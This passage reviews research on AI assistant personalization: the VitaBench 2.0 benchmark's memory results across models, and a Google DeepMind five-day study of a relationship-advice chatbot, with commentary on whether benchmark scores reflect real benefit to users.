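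The conversations only simulate the bookings, so an assistant can complete a task by saying the right things. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants 66 working tools in a simulated environment for deliveries, shops and restaurants, and travel. It has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences. Each user has a series of at least ten tasks, and between tasks the assistant sees new conversations, searches, orders and reviews. Some of these reveal a new or changed preference, and others are irrelevant or misleading.

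Each model attempted every task four times, and GPT-4.1 judged the results against a list of requirements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3% of attempts with the full history in its context. It succeeded all four times on only 33.7% of tasks, and such consistency matters to anyone who wants an assistant to do their shopping.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the full history with one of two kinds of memory. In one, the model writes and updates its own notes about the user. In the other, a search retrieves past records similar to the request. The table gives the average success rate for six of the 27 model configurations.

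| Model | Full history | Own notes | Retrieved records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0% | 23.1% | 20.5% |

Retrieval lowered the score in 17 configurations, but the models' own notes raised it in 14 of 27, so the paper's conclusion that most models got worse with either kind of memory holds only for retrieval. Whether memory helped depended mainly on how strong the model was. All six configurations that scored above 42% with the full history did worse with both kinds of memory, while the weakest models gained from both. Strong models can apparently find what they need in the full history, and notes or retrieval then remove details they would have used. Even an imperfect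 selection helps weak models because they have trouble finding what they need in the full history.

This differs from PersonaMem-v3, where a written memory helped GPT-5.5 handle changed preferences. VitaBench has no result for that model, and its tasks may depend more on small details from earlier orders. Either way, adding memory doesn't always improve results.

Models still failed about half the tasks when Chen and colleagues gave them the user's true preferences. The Claude models succeeded 51.2% of the time and the DeepSeek models 52.7%, compared with averages of 46.0% and 44.1% in the standard test. Claude Opus 4.6 classified most of the errors made by two DeepSeek models as preference errors, such as ordering a popular item instead of one the user would like. Running the same tasks without any personal preferences would show how much of the difficulty comes from the ordering and booking.

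Some tasks also require the assistant to notice that it lacks a fact and either ask the user or look it up. The Claude models' average fell to 27.4% on these tasks. The four main suites don't reward asking a question, and PrefEval may count a question as an unhelpful reply.

As in PersonaLens, however, a language model plays the user. It can check whether an order meets its listed preferences, but not whether a real person would enjoy the meal.

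### Five days of advice: the Google DeepMind study

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested how personalization affects people by having 992 participants talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how people show appreciation.

Participants first filled in a long survey about their life, personality and interests. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups. The control group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory group's chatbot received a summary of all previous sessions, updated each night. The survey group's chatbot received a description of the participant, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the survey answers. Participants rated the chatbot every day and answered further questions before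 and after the study.

People noticed the personalization. Both personalized groups felt more strongly than the control group that the chatbot knew them and tailored its replies. The table gives this and the other main results as Cohen's $d$, a difference divided by the spread of the scores. Values around 0.2 usually count as small and values around 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | Trend in the study | Memory against control | Survey against control |
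|---|---|---|---|
| Replies felt personalized | Asked only at the end | Higher (0.67) | Higher (0.79) |
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose in all groups | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Competence and usefulness | Rose in all groups | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Willingness to follow the advice | Rose in all groups | Lower at first (−0.35) | Lower at first (−0.41), then rose faster |
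| Personal details in messages | Rose in all groups | Rose faster | No clear difference |
| Belief that it is fine to seek advice from chatbots | Rose overall | Lower at the end (−0.23) | Lower at the end (−0.16) |
| Comfort with asking human experts | Fell in the control and memory groups | No clear difference | Higher at the end (0.29) |

People found the chatbot more useful and competent, and felt closer to it, as the days went by, whether or not it remembered them. A developer might attribute these changes to personalization, but they happened without it. Akbulut and colleagues attribute them to repeated exposure. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can't separate the effect of exposure from the effects of changing topics or of taking part in a study.

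The lower willingness to follow advice is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But on the first day, the effect was nearly as large in the memory group, whose chatbot had no memories yet, as in the survey group. The researchers point out in a footnote that the memory group's chatbot already had its instructions on how to personalize. Those instructions may have made the advice less appealing in both groups, for example by changing its tone. The effect later shrank, most clearly in the survey group.

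Personalization had some other effects, though most were small. The memory group's messages contained more personal details as the week went on, but this group didn't report deeper or more intimate conversations than the others. In a final task, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. The personalized groups didn't accept more of the impossible suggestions, but the memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones. That result, like those on usefulness, competence and willingness to follow advice, was exploratory and wasn't corrected for the study's many comparisons. Neither form of personalization made people regret sharing information or find the chatbot creepier.

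A benchmark can measure personalization correctly and still be a poor measure of whether it helps users. In this study, a judge that checked whether the replies reflected the user's profile would presumably have scored both personalized groups above the control group, and the participants would have agreed. Yet they didn't find the personalized chatbot more useful.

The result doesn't show that personalization is useless in general. In a 15-minute conversation about a relationship, people can explain whatever matters, so a stored profile may have little to add. It may help more with a task like booking a restaurant for someone with an allergy. The study also tested only personalization through the prompt. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred replies from models fine-tuned on preference data to both non-personalized replies and those personalized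 through the prompt. With about 330 people per group, rather than the 380 planned to detect a difference of 0.3, the study could also have missed small effects.

A benchmark score can stand in for benefit only if researchers show that models with higher scores also help their users more on the kinds of requests those users send. That comparison needs a control group. In this study, ratings climbed just as much for people whose chatbot kept no memory from one day to the next as for people whose chatbot did, so a company that added memory to its assistant and saw ratings climb over the following week might wrongly credit the new feature.
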